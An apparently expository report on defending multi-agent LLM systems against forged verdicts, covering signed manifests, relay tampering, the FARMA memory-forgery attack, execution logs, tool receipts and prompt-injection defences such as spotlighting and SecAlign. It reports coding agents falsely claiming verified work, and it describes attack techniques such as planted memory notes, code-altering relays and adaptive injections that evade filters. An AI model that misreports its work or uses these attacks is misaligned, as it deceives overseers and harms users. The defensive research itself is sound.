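To measure what signing adds, Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that chooses settings for fictional business requests. An orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a handoff, a message listing the requirements the decision must meet. Two workers propose values for different settings, and a merger combines them into a final decision. A forger can alter these requirements in the same way as a verdict.

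Each of the 48 tasks had three settings and two mandatory requirements. In one task, giving someone administrator access required a security review, and a review barred an outside supplier from network access. The request also said the team would prefer both the administrator and the supplier to have access. If the second requirement was lost before it reached the merger, this preference would give the merger good reason to break it.

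Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of handoff. With the two simplest, free text and a structured list of requirements in JSON, the system carried out whatever the merger decided.

They also tested a manifest, which lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, with a formula that code can evaluate. Code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request and later tests the merger's decision against every formula. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the correction also fails, the system refuses to act. The signed version works the same way, but if the signature is wrong, the system stops before any worker reads the manifest.

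The attacks entered at different points:

- A relay rewrote a requirement after the orchestrator had sent it, for example by relaxing a limit or turning the requirement into advice.
- A false tool result told one worker that the user had revised a requirement.
- A false tool result told the merger that a requirement was only advisory.

The main measure was the rate of unsafe commits, which are decisions the system carried out even though they broke at least one of the user's original requirements. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the rate across the three attacks fell from 69.4% with the structured list to 9.0% with the signed manifest, a drop of 60.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 51.4 to 69.4).

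### How much of the fall came from the signature

The unsigned manifest makes it possible to separate the signature from the rest of the defence. The table shows unsafe commits with Qwen3-8B.

| Condition | Structured list | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement rewritten on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| False tool result to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
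| False tool result to the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The unsigned manifest had an average unsafe commit rate of 35.4% across the three attacks. The manifest and its check therefore account for 34 percentage points of the fall, and the signature for 26. The signature helped only against the attack on the message in transit, so a different mix of attacks would give different shares.

The zero in the last column was guaranteed, because any change to a signed manifest makes the signature fail. The 79.2% beside it is more informative because it shows that checking a decision in code gives little protection when an attacker can rewrite the rule the code enforces.

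Most of the manifest's own benefit seems to have come from the code check. With an unsigned manifest and no attack, 64.6% of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement, compared with 56.2% when it worked from the structured list. Stating the requirements more precisely had not improved its decisions, but the code caught many of the bad ones. Of 61 faulty decisions that followed the false tool results, the code flagged 78.7%, while a language model given the same information flagged 59.0%.

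The system avoided many unsafe commits by refusing to act. Without an attack, it decided correctly in 43.8% of runs with either the structured list or the signed manifest, and it refused in 39.6% of runs with the signed manifest. When the relay rewrote requirements, the system refused in 97.9% of runs and completed none correctly. An attacker who controlled the relay could no longer choose the outcome but could still stop the work.

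Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, which made far fewer mistakes on their own. Without an attack, the signed manifest raised the unsafe commit rate above that of the structured list, from 2.8% to 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b. The orchestrators had sometimes recorded a requirement wrongly, and the code then enforced the wrong version. Correct decisions also fell, from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b. For gpt-oss-20b, much of this loss occurred because the orchestrator produced no usable manifest in eight of the 36 tasks.

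When the relay rewrote requirements, signing the manifest still reduced these models' unsafe commit rates from 50.0% and 91.7% to zero. In a small test, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, followed the forged requirement in nine of 12 tasks without a signature and in none with one. For models that rarely lose a requirement by accident, the main reason to sign the manifest is therefore to prevent forgery.

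The signed manifest required moderately more computation than the structured list. Averaged over all conditions, it used 1.25 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Part of the increase came from a second model that the researchers ran only for comparison.

### False information before signing

The signed manifest still allowed some unsafe commits because the orchestrator made mistakes before anything was signed. Its most common mistake was to record a preference as a requirement. Even without an attack, Qwen3-8B did this for 54 of the 139 items in its manifests. When the researchers replaced these manifests with correct ones, unsafe commits fell to zero in every condition.

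An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added one false line to the material the orchestrator read before writing the manifest. They used the line to withdraw a requirement, change it or tell the orchestrator to omit it. The rule that every item must quote the request did not prevent this, because the false line was now part of the text the orchestrator had received.

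| Model | Signed manifest, no attack | Signed manifest, false line | Unsigned manifest, false line | Structured list, false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 80.6% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 97.2% |

Under this attack, every unsafe commit with a signed manifest came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it. Qwen3-8B did better than gpt-oss-20b partly because the false line corrupted 62.5% of its manifests, compared with all of gpt-oss-20b's. The code also blocked many of Qwen3-8B's decisions for breaking requirements that the attacker had not touched.

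The same would happen if the sender in the length-check example were corrupted. The auditing agent's software would sign the false report, and the reviewer's software would correctly find it authentic and unchanged.

### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues also proposed eight checks for code to run before it signs a manifest, and tested six of them. Each item must quote its supporting text, and the user's own text must be kept separate from forwarded material. An item counts as mandatory only if its sentence contains a word such as "must". Exceptions must stay attached to the rules they modify. The code also checks that every mandatory sentence in the request is covered by an item, and it refuses to sign if any check fails.

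The researchers applied these checks to the recorded runs, without calling the models again.

| Model | Unsafe commits with the false line, before and after the checks | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that would have been correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% → 0% | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9% → 0% | 11.1% (4 of 36) | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 97.2% → 0% | 22.2% (8 of 36) | 0 |

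The refusal rates overstate how much useful work the checks blocked. Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe commit and 11 would have produced no decision anyway. The checks were also selective. Refusing requests at random, at the same rate as the checks refused harmless ones, would have left about 10 of Qwen3-8B's 18 unsafe commits.

The search for uncovered requirements flagged all 76 manifests that had led to unsafe commits, whereas labelling which text came from the user changed no outcome. An attacker could avoid the search by keeping the original quotation and changing only the formula beside it. Liu and Gao's false guarantees had a similar form.

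Another reason the zeros are a best case is that the researchers took some of the words the checks look for from the false lines used in the attack, and did not test an adaptive attack. The harmless requests contained no forwarded material, so the test could not show how often the checks would reject legitimate documents. Chen and colleagues recommend asking a person to confirm requirements that authorise irreversible actions, but they did not test this.

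### Signing a model's response at its source

An agent's report can also be false because somebody altered the language model's response before it reached the agent. Many coding agents let users send requests through a relay, a service that forwards them to a model provider. Users often do this to save money or avoid regional restrictions. The relay decrypts the traffic, so it can change what the model wrote. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 interactive agents and similar applications for *Rewriting the Response Path*, and 23 accepted a custom connection of this kind or the user's own access key. They cite a study by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues that found that nine of 428 relays on sale inserted code into responses.

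In one demonstration by Luo and colleagues, a model correctly fixed a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. The relay changed a single line of the fix so that the program no longer made text from users safe to display. The agent applied the altered code, ran the unit tests and reported a verified fix. All the tests passed because they didn't cover the flaw the relay introduced. This attack succeeded with all five models the researchers tried.

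Larger experiments covered 12 Django problems and APPS, a set of programming exercises. On the Django problems, the altered fixes failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% without an attack. On APPS, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

Luo and colleagues' defence, sign-c, has the model provider sign the parts of a response that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls, in order, with the identifier, name and arguments of each, and the stated reason why the model stopped writing. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The provider signs

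b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, c is the set of signed fields, κ puts each into canonical form and H computes a hash. Including q stops the relay from presenting a genuine response as the answer to a different question. The user's program also signs each outgoing request, so that the relay can't change it unnoticed.

A relay could remove the signature and present the response as an ordinary unsigned one. To detect this, the user's program must already have a record that the provider signs its responses, and with which key. The program can get this information directly from the provider, or its developers can distribute it with the program. If the relay also supplies the program, the user needs another way to confirm that the program is genuine.

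In tests, sign-c rejected all 353 altered APPS responses and all 58 altered Django responses. It accepted all 694 unaltered responses in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Signing, encryption and checking added about 3 milliseconds to a typical response time of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. The tests showed no false rejections only for relays that reorder fields or change spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test responses that arrive in pieces or are converted from one provider's format to another's.

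The most important limitation for injected verdicts is that sign-c does not sign ordinary text. If the auditing model writes that the length check is missing, the relay can change the text to claim that the check is present. Signing the text would protect it, but when Luo and colleagues tried this, harmless reformatting caused false rejections. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model deliver its verdict as a tool-call argument, which sign-c does sign.

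Model providers would also have to adopt the scheme. Luo and colleagues report that providers currently attach no such signatures. For the tests, the researchers ran the signing program themselves.

### Which false verdicts signing stops

Signing stops a forged message as long as the attacker can't use the sender's key and the receiving code rejects messages without a valid signature. It might not have stopped the attack on Safin and colleagues' Validator, because a routine that replaces an agent may also gain access to its key. The same problem comes up again with enforcement in code. Whether signing would have stopped the impostor agents in Bappy and colleagues' pipeline also depends on who held the keys.

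The system has to refuse unsigned verdicts from every route by which they can arrive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the two false tool results reached the worker and the merger outside the signed manifest, and the signature did not change the unsafe commit rate. Yao and colleagues' false approval, which appeared in a customer's own note, would present the same problem. Signing the supervisor's real messages would help only if the system ignored any unsigned approval.

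Signing does not stop a corrupted sender, as the false line added before signing showed. Signed memory has the same weakness if an attacker has influenced the reasoning an agent stores. But if each agent has its own key, investigators can later establish which agent issued a false verdict. AP2 similarly lets merchants and payment companies use signed mandates as evidence in a dispute.

Whether signing stops a summariser from dropping a warning depends on who signs the summary. Shortening the auditor's signed report breaks its signature, so the receiver would reject the summary instead of reading a claim without its warning. But developers who want the summariser to be useful will probably let it sign its own output, and a summary that omits the warning would then pass the check. To preserve the warning, the pipeline would have to deliver the auditor's original signed report as well. Chen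 and colleagues included a relay that compressed messages, but they told it to keep the format, and the system rejected only 2.1% of the signed manifests that the relay passed on.

### Whether a signature makes false content more convincing

One objection to signing is that it might make false verdicts more convincing. If a model treats "signed" as meaning "true", it would trust a corrupted sender more when that sender's messages are signed.

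The attack before signing offers a partial test. The signed and unsigned manifests had the same false content, and the only difference the workers and the merger saw was a signature code. Their instructions explained that trusted software computed it. Unsafe commits were no more common with the signature than without it in any of the three model families. For gpt-oss-20b they were less common (63.9% with the signature against 80.6% without), which Chen and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation in the models' responses.

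This is limited evidence against the objection. With gemma-4-12b, almost every run ended in an unsafe commit with or without the signature, so the signature could have done little to raise the rate. The signature also appeared as a meaningless string of characters. A message labelled as coming from a verified security auditor might have more influence, since Brown and colleagues found that a false note misled judges most when it was attributed to an expert.

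Developers can reduce this risk by having code, rather than the model, check signatures. The code can discard messages that fail and pass on the rest without telling the model that they passed. The model then has no label to misread, but it still needs another way to check whether the verdict is true.

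## Checking claims against a record of what was executed

Signing does not stop a corrupted sender, but many false verdicts concern supposed events, such as an audit or a manager's approval of a refund. If the event happened, the system may have a record of it. Code can look for the event in a log that only trusted code can write, rather than judge the statement by its wording or signature. An attacker may be able to add a sentence to the agent's memory saying that a check took place, but can't add the matching log entry.

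### Forged memories of safety checks

Agents with long-term memory store notes about their past decisions and read them during later tasks. If a note records that the agent has already validated a data source, the agent may skip the validation to save work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA, which exploits this by planting notes about safety checks that never took place. The attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory, for example through a hijacked plugin, but needs no access to the agent's code or instructions.

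The attacker starts with three notes stating that another component has already completed the checks, then adds ten more, each citing the earlier ones as precedent. The extra notes make the agent more likely to retrieve a false one. They also defeat filters that look for unusual entries, because the forged notes become the majority.

Karamchandani and colleagues tested a simulated medical agent that was supposed to validate patient data before importing it. With each of three models, FARMA made the agent skip validation in all 50 trials. It succeeded less often with a question-answering agent (52% of trials) and a shopping agent (48%), possibly because those agents could also see documents or product listings that competed with the false notes.

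They also built a defence, SENTINEL, whose main component scores each note on five signs of forgery:

- The note reads like the agent's own reasoning but comes from an outside source.
- It cites more earlier runs than the memory contains.
- It contains many stock phrases about established practice.
- It describes an implausibly perfect record.
- It opens in a format typical of the forgeries.

The filter averages the five scores and rejects the note if the result exceeds 0.5. This cut FARMA's success rate to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent. The filter rejected none of 326 genuine notes. But the attacker controls most of what the filter examines. In a preliminary test, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the signs and paraphrased the notes.

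### A log of completed safety steps

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, leave the agent's memory as it is but don't let it decide whether to skip a safety step. The code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log, and adds an entry only when a safety step runs. Entry *i* contains the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ (such as a data source), a step number sᵢ and an authentication code mᵢ:

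mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁

The symbol ‖ joins the fields, and pᵢ is the previous entry's code, or a fixed starting value for the first entry. HMAC is the shared-key method from the previous section, but here only the trusted code holds the key k. Because each entry's code depends on the one before, anyone without the key who alters, inserts or removes an entry in the middle breaks the chain. An attacker could cut entries off the end, but this would only make the agent repeat a step.

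When the agent proposes to skip safety step S for subject x, the trusted code follows this procedure:

1. Recompute the authentication codes for the whole log.
2. If any code is wrong, carry out S.
3. If all are correct, look for an entry whose action is S and whose subject is x.
4. If there is one, allow the agent to skip the step. Otherwise, carry out S.

In the length-check example, the reviewing model might read a forged note saying that an auditor has already examined the file. However convincing the note was, the code would still run the audit because it would find no audit entry for that file.

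Rahman and Kim also tried a simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever run. It accepted an entry that an attacker had forged without the key and a genuine entry about a different subject. The full procedure rejected both.

### Comparison with signing and filtering

Rahman and Kim compared the log with five alternatives on medical, question-answering and shopping tasks like those in the FARMA study. They tested the original style of forged note and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The adaptive notes avoided the signs SENTINEL looks for and implied in ordinary language that somebody had already dealt with the matter. The last column shows how often agents could still skip a step that had really taken place.

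| Defence | Adaptive attack success, GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always repeat the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Execution log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signing gave no protection because the hijacked plugin had permission to write to memory, so its false notes carried valid signatures. The attack succeeded in 99 to 100% of trials with the two GPT models. It succeeded less often with Llama, but the rate was the same without any defence, so the lower figure reflects how often that model missed the hint. With the original, more explicit notes, the attack succeeded in every trial on all three models despite signing.

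SENTINEL stopped all the original notes but almost none of the reworded ones. Rewording them took little skill. When Rahman and Kim gave a language model the list of signs and asked it to write notes without them, at least one note in its first batch of eight passed the filter and deceived the target model. SENTINEL also blocked about a third of legitimate skips, because it rejected genuine notes written like an audit log, one of the three styles tested. The rate therefore depends on how an agent writes its notes.

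In a separate run of the same size, none of the 300 adaptive attacks on each model succeeded with the execution log in place. The zeros follow from the design. The log had no entry for the skipped step, so the code carried it out whatever the model had decided. The legitimate tests began with a real entry, so the code did not interfere.

Always repeating the step was just as safe, and the log's only advantage is that it saves work. For a quick format check, repetition may be better because it needs no log or key. A log is more useful when the step is a slow audit or a request for a person's approval. A lookup in a log with 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini.

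All three models date from 2024, and the attack might work more or less often on current ones. The log should protect current models too, since it does not depend on the model's judgement.

### What an execution log leaves open

The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. If a false note leads the agent to take some other harmful action, the agent doesn't check the log. Rahman and Kim state this limit and add that an entry lets the agent skip a step indefinitely, even if the underlying data has since changed. An attacker could exploit this by having harmless code audited and then altering it, unless the entry expires or contains a hash of the audited code, as a well-made signed report does.

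The published format also has no field for a step's result, so a validation that ran and failed would satisfy the lookup just as one that passed would. Adding the result would fix this, but the log would still show only what the auditor concluded. If a misleading comment in the code led the auditor to report that the missing length check exists, the log would correctly record that an audit ran and found the code safe. An execution log can expose a corrupted sender that misreports whether a step ran, but not one that did the work and reached the wrong conclusion.

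Approvals are a better fit, because an approval is itself an event. The agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example could not confirm the department head's approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a system that could. A firm's policy lets its agent email a document only if a person has approved a grant on a separate authorisation server. The grant names the recipient and contains a hash of the attachment, so approval for one document doesn't cover another. In one incident, the agent's log shows only that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The server has no grant for the email, so sending it broke the policy.

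### Receipts for tool calls

An agent's answer may contain many claims about what its tools returned, most of them unrelated to safety steps. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a receipt for every tool call so that code can check these claims. The runtime, the ordinary code that carries out the model's tool calls, creates and signs each receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as email senders.

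The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. After writing its answer, it labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. It also names the receipt that supports the claim. A checking program then verifies the receipt and compares it with the claim. If the model writes that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records three, the program marks the claim as unreliable.

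Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. Two thirds contained an inserted error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| The answer describes a tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| The answer says there were no results when there were some | 91.3% |
| The answer changes a fact in the results | 89.1% |
| The answer gives the wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| The answer presents an inference as a result | 82.3% |
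| The answer cites a source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports that the method detected 91% of errors overall, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. But the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall detection rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 87%. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences detected 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean answers.

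Looking up a receipt is exact, so many of the missed errors probably come from matching sentences to receipts. The labels are also a weak point, because only 85 to 92% of answers included them, depending on the model, and a dishonest model could label an inference as a direct result.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks answers without relying on the model's own labels. A separate program between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for each call, recording whether the tool rejected it, tried and failed, or succeeded. A small classifier then finds sentences in the answer that report a completed action, and code checks the receipts for a successful call of the same kind on the same target.

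The system judged 93.2% of 250 stored cases correctly. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound answers. Six of these false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names, and the other seven were honest reports that an action had failed. This many false alarms would be a serious problem if a flag blocked the answer, but Maxwell's system only makes the agent try again.

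Even an intact receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. For example, an attacker might pair a statement that one file is safe with the genuine audit record of another file. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by hashing the exact claim together with the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the preceding steps of the run. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. Storing a citation and a log separately caught only 18% of the attacks that moved a claim to a different context.

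The hash does not show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the cited passage. They worded 16 unsupported claims to satisfy the rule, and all 16 passed. "The length check is present" and "the length check is missing" differ by one word, so a rule like this would accept either claim even if the passage stated the other.

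### Reports of success without a matching record

Agents often report success that the record does not support, even when nobody is attacking them. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* examines AITRAP, a live system in which a coordinating agent tells the others that it has fixed defects in their shared software. The 179 announcements studied contained ten claims about specific code changes, and the study searched for each fix in the file the agent had named.

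Four of the ten cases failed the check. In two, the fix was in a different file. In a third, the file had the right name but was in a folder outside the search. The researchers could not reproduce their own verdict on the fourth, because the code they had reported missing was present. The 40% failure rate therefore shows that the announcements were unreliable guides to where the fixes were, but does not establish that any fix was missing. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12 to 74%. The researchers operate AITRAP and did the checking themselves, and they examined the code without running it.

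A larger study, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), found a lower rate. In 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another, coding agents marked their work as verified without running a relevant test after their last change. These counts are approximate because a single AI assistant reviewed the flagged runs.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same problem when models built new agents. Of six reports that the records contradicted, four said that code worked or that the model had verified it, although the final version had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success for a file that differed from every version it had tested. A log that recorded only "tests passed" would support such a report, but adding a hash of the tested code would expose the mismatch. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the record.

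### Who writes the record

Many systems already log each agent's run, but the log usually comes from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, modified one harness to falsify its log during 28 runs. In half of them it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness also protected the log with a hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs because it could detect only changes made after the harness had written an entry.

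Reading the log carefully did not help much either. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones.

A second log kept outside the harness did help. It recorded all messages to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Code compared the two logs for missing or added items and exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Dai and colleagues inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

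The second log also revealed accidental gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness prompted it to retry and recorded neither the original reply nor its own rejection of it. For this and a similar reason, 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete logs.

A missing entry does little harm in Rahman and Kim's design, since the agent repeats the step. It matters more when someone uses a log to show that an agent never did something. Zhao and colleagues point out that signatures and hash chains can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Finding such a gap requires comparing the log with an independent source that every such action must pass through, such as a mail gateway that records each outgoing email.

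In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service handling the agent's request writes the record. After carrying out or refusing the request, the service signs an encrypted receipt and adds it to a log that the agent does not control. The agent's owner can find and decrypt the receipts. This protects against a dishonest harness, but every service has to take part, and a dishonest service could still sign a false receipt.

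### Correct results in misleading words

A tool can do its work correctly and still mislead the agent through the text it returns. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772 items but could return only 20. The tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not mention the rest. A receipt for this call would be genuine, but it would support an agent that falsely told the user there were 20 documents.

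Jeffries found four kinds of omission and wrote a clearer version of each output. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions using both versions. In a separate test, the same models acted as verifiers and judged whether the tool's output supported a fixed false answer.

| What the original wording left out | Agents' answers with unsupported claims, original → clearer wording | Verifiers accepting the false answer, original → clearer wording |
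|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of the text | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| There were more results than the tool listed | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| An ID number referred to a document, not a scanned page | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

For the first three omissions, the clearer wording reversed all 90 of the verifiers' judgements. The verifiers had been comparing the answer with an incomplete account of what the tool did, so more careful reading could not have revealed the missing facts. In a further test, Jeffries selected 46 false answers written by agents and asked two verifiers to judge each one. The verifiers accepted the answers in 88 of 92 judgements when asked whether the output supported them, but in none when given the missing facts and asked whether the answers were correct.

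Clearer labels did little to stop agents from presenting a document's ID number as the number of a scanned page. Nearly every document number was also a valid number for some unrelated scan. Jeffries recommends having code reject the wrong type of number instead of relying on the model to distinguish the types by their labels.

The percentages do not show how common such omissions are, because Jeffries chose cases from known faults in one system. The agents also had only one tool result and could not search again. The clearer versions sometimes told the model what not to conclude, so part of the improvement may come from those instructions.

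In the length-check example, a search tool might examine only the first part of a large file and report that it found no unsafe copying. Basu's checker would accept an agent's statement that the file contained none, since the receipt would record zero results. The checker could catch the error only if the receipt also recorded how much of the file the tool had searched.

### Provenance that an attacker can write

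Some checks on an agent's log depend on provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it on the way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that flags a bank transfer if the payee has not appeared earlier in the user's account data. An attacker's account number would normally appear only in a malicious email, while a regular supplier's would be in the payment history. In recorded runs of AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used in the signing tests, the rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and six of 25 harmless runs.

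They then added one line to each of the 403 flagged records, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine account entry. The rule now treated the payee as known in 94.0% of the records and no longer flagged them. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 flagged runs. Mentioning the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect, because both rules checked only structured entries.

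Accepting entries only from tool results does not solve the problem. The email rule already had this restriction, but the malicious text can itself arrive in a tool result, such as the contents of an inbox. Kekatos and colleagues instead required the entry to come from the response to a lookup that the agent had issued:

known(p) ↔ once(lookup(t) ∧ next result(t, p))

A payee or recipient p counts as known only if the agent earlier made lookup t and its result contained p. With this requirement, the added line reversed none of the flagged runs. The rules still detected the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms.

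Kekatos and colleagues changed stored records without running any agents, so the test does not show how often an attacker could plant such a line in practice. The stricter rule also does not protect against an attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. Even without doing either, an attacker could probably send the user a small payment to get their own account into the genuine payment history, where a lookup would find it.

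## Marking trusted and untrusted text inside the prompt

Signatures and execution logs rely on ordinary code. A simpler approach changes how the prompt presents outside text and leaves the model to decide whether to trust it. In the length-check example, a developer could put the audit report between special markers and tell the reviewing model not to trust anything inside them. No code enforces the markers, so they help only if the model recognises them and changes its behaviour.

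### Delimiters, roles and trained channels

A model reads its developer's instructions, its user's request and any retrieved documents as one long sequence of text. Developers first tried to separate the parts with delimiters, strings that mark where outside text starts and ends. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, can alter the outside text throughout, for example by putting a special character between its words, so that even a command hidden in the middle is marked as outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model is no longer following it.

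Chat systems also give each message a role, such as system, user or tool, and mark the role with reserved delimiters. Instruction hierarchy training, also proposed in 2024, teaches a model to rank these roles. The model should follow the developer over the user, and either of them over text that a tool returns.

StruQ uses ordinary code to put the user's instruction in one channel and outside text in a separate data channel. Developers then fine-tune the model on clean examples and on examples with a command planted in the data channel. In both cases, the training target is the correct response to the user's real instruction (*LocalAlign*, 2026). SecAlign instead trains on pairs of responses to the same planted command, one that continues with the user's task and one that obeys the command. Training makes the response that continues with the task more likely relative to the other. Meta SecAlign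 applies this method to large general-purpose models.

These methods do well against known attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign cut the success rate of ordinary planted commands from 18.7% to zero in simulated AgentDojo tasks. Commands written to wait for a later message still succeeded in 11.8% of runs. The command was already in the conversation history when the user's message triggered it, so nothing suspicious arrived through the untrusted channel at that point. Commercial models now receive similar training. With no other defence, GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of 935 planted commands in tests by Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026).

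*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that the training can also make models refuse harmless requests and perform worse on ordinary inputs, because they learn shortcuts based on how an attack usually looks.

### Adaptive attacks on marked prompts

A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a planted text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. In one version a language model rewrote the most successful candidates, and in another the attacking model itself learned from the scores. More than 500 people also took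 part in a competition to break the defences by hand.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, usually because the planted text imitated instructions from the system. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and many attempts, so the figures show that attackers can break these defences but don't measure how often they will.

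Newer methods train on harder examples. *LocalAlign* points out that StruQ and Meta SecAlign learned from templates and hand-written attacks. It instead generates adversarial examples that lie close to the correct response. *SecPO* (2026) also uses adversarial training. Results from image recognition give some reason to expect this to help. Nasr and colleagues note that the training that produced real robustness there used attacks optimised during training, although it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

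Several of the successful attacks relied on false statements. In one, the attacker invented an access rule that blocked the user's task until the agent added a stranger to the workspace. In another, the attacker invented a company policy that required the agent to delete a file whenever it moved an appointment. Both attacks led to an unwanted action by making it seem to follow from the facts.

### Why an injected verdict gets through

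According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), spotlighting, StruQ and related defences protect the prompt, the instruction channel or the order of privilege. An injected verdict threatens none of these, because it is not presented as an instruction. *SPA* (2026) makes the same point about payments, where an agent can carry out exactly the steps its user intended and still send the money to an account number supplied by an attacker.

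Training on separate channels may even encourage blind trust. StruQ's clean examples teach the model to use the data to answer the question, and the same habit leads a reviewer to act on a false audit report.

Like a signature, a marker that shows only where text came from can't distinguish a corrupted auditor's report from an honest auditor's, because both have the same delimiters around them.

A marker could be more useful if it showed how far to believe a statement as well as whether to obey it. Tests of solver results, search labels and authorisation claims examine this idea.

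### A solver's answer beside a contradicting note

A solver is a program that can determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Its answer can come with a proof that other software checks. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026), five open models received a formula and the solver's checked answer, and only had to report the result to a user. Without an attack, the only errors were four by Llama-3.1-8B in 240 trials.

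Huang and Deng then planted text that contradicted the solver, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. They also tried a hardened prompt that labelled the formula and notes as untrusted, gave priority to the solver's verdict and told the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text. The table shows how often the model gave the user the opposite of the correct conclusion.

| Planted text | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
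|---|---|---|
| Blatant attack inside the formula | 70% | 7% |
| Authoritative statement inside the formula | 47% | 14% |
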